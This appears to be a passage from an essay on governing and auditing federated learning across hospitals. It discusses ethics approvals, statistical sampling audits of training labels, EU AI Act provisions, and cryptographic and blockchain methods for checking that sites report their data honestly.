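Some of this paperwork is already routine. Every site that directly joined the brain-tumour federation needed approval from its own ethics board. *Development and Design of FLKit* (2026) describes a free toolkit for planning health federations, which need legal agreements, rules on data access, and procedures for owning and reusing the model. According to *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025), consortium agreements may also need a procedure to keep the data of patients who withdraw consent out of future analyses. But there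 is little guidance on running such arrangements. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) cites a review of 39 papers in which only seven examined how to govern a federation, and none gave practical instructions.

Auditors who have only the documentation must trust the site that wrote it. An ethics approval, for example, shows that a hospital may use its scans, but not that the labels are correct.

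An independent auditor could visit the site and compare a random sample of the training data with the original medical records. If a fraction $p$ of a large dataset is faulty, the chance that a sample of $n$ records contains at least one fault is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An auditor who samples 60 records has a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty record if 5% are faulty, but only a 45% chance if 1% are. At Site 48, the auditor could have checked the records of all 46 patients. The auditor would not need a copy of the data, and by visiting several hospitals could notice differences in how they outline tumours, which no hospital could discover alone.

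The Act leaves room for this approach in Recital 67, which says developers can use third parties that offer certified checks of data governance and dataset integrity. The method is practical, since monitors in clinical trials already visit hospitals to compare reported results with patients' files. However, Pati and colleagues describe no such audit of their sites, and it would have been expensive. Checking up to 60 patients at each of the 49 training sites would give a specialist as many as 2,940 cases to review. On-site audits of millions of phones are not feasible.

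A dishonest hospital could also show the auditor one dataset and train on another. Cryptography can make this harder. Before training, the hospital gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of its data, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single record. The auditor can later check that the data the hospital shows match the fingerprint. With a more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, the hospital could prove a fact about the fingerprinted data, such as the share of patients over 65, without showing anyone the records. In principle, it could also prove that its update came from those data, but this takes far more computation.

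Proofs of this kind have not yet reached working scale in federated learning. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) presents CryptoFair-FL, a system that verifies fairness measures without pooling the data. Its developers estimate that it could serve about 100 institutions on current hardware, which would be enough for most hospital federations. They projected this figure from the amount of computation required rather than measuring it in a working federation of that size. The computation grows in proportion to $n\log n$ for $n$ participants, so going from 50 to 100 would increase it about 2.4 times. The paper also presents the system as a way to examine training data for bias under Article 10. Even if it does this well, it covers only one of the article's tasks, and a model can be equally accurate for men and women while many of its training labels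 are wrong.

Other researchers have tried recording each step of data processing on a blockchain, a shared log that no single party can rewrite. Woisetschläger and colleagues still consider data tampering an unsolved problem. If a clerk labels a tumour as fat before the hospital makes its first entry, the log will preserve the wrong label, and any proof based on it will still be valid. To find the error, someone has to compare the label with the scan.
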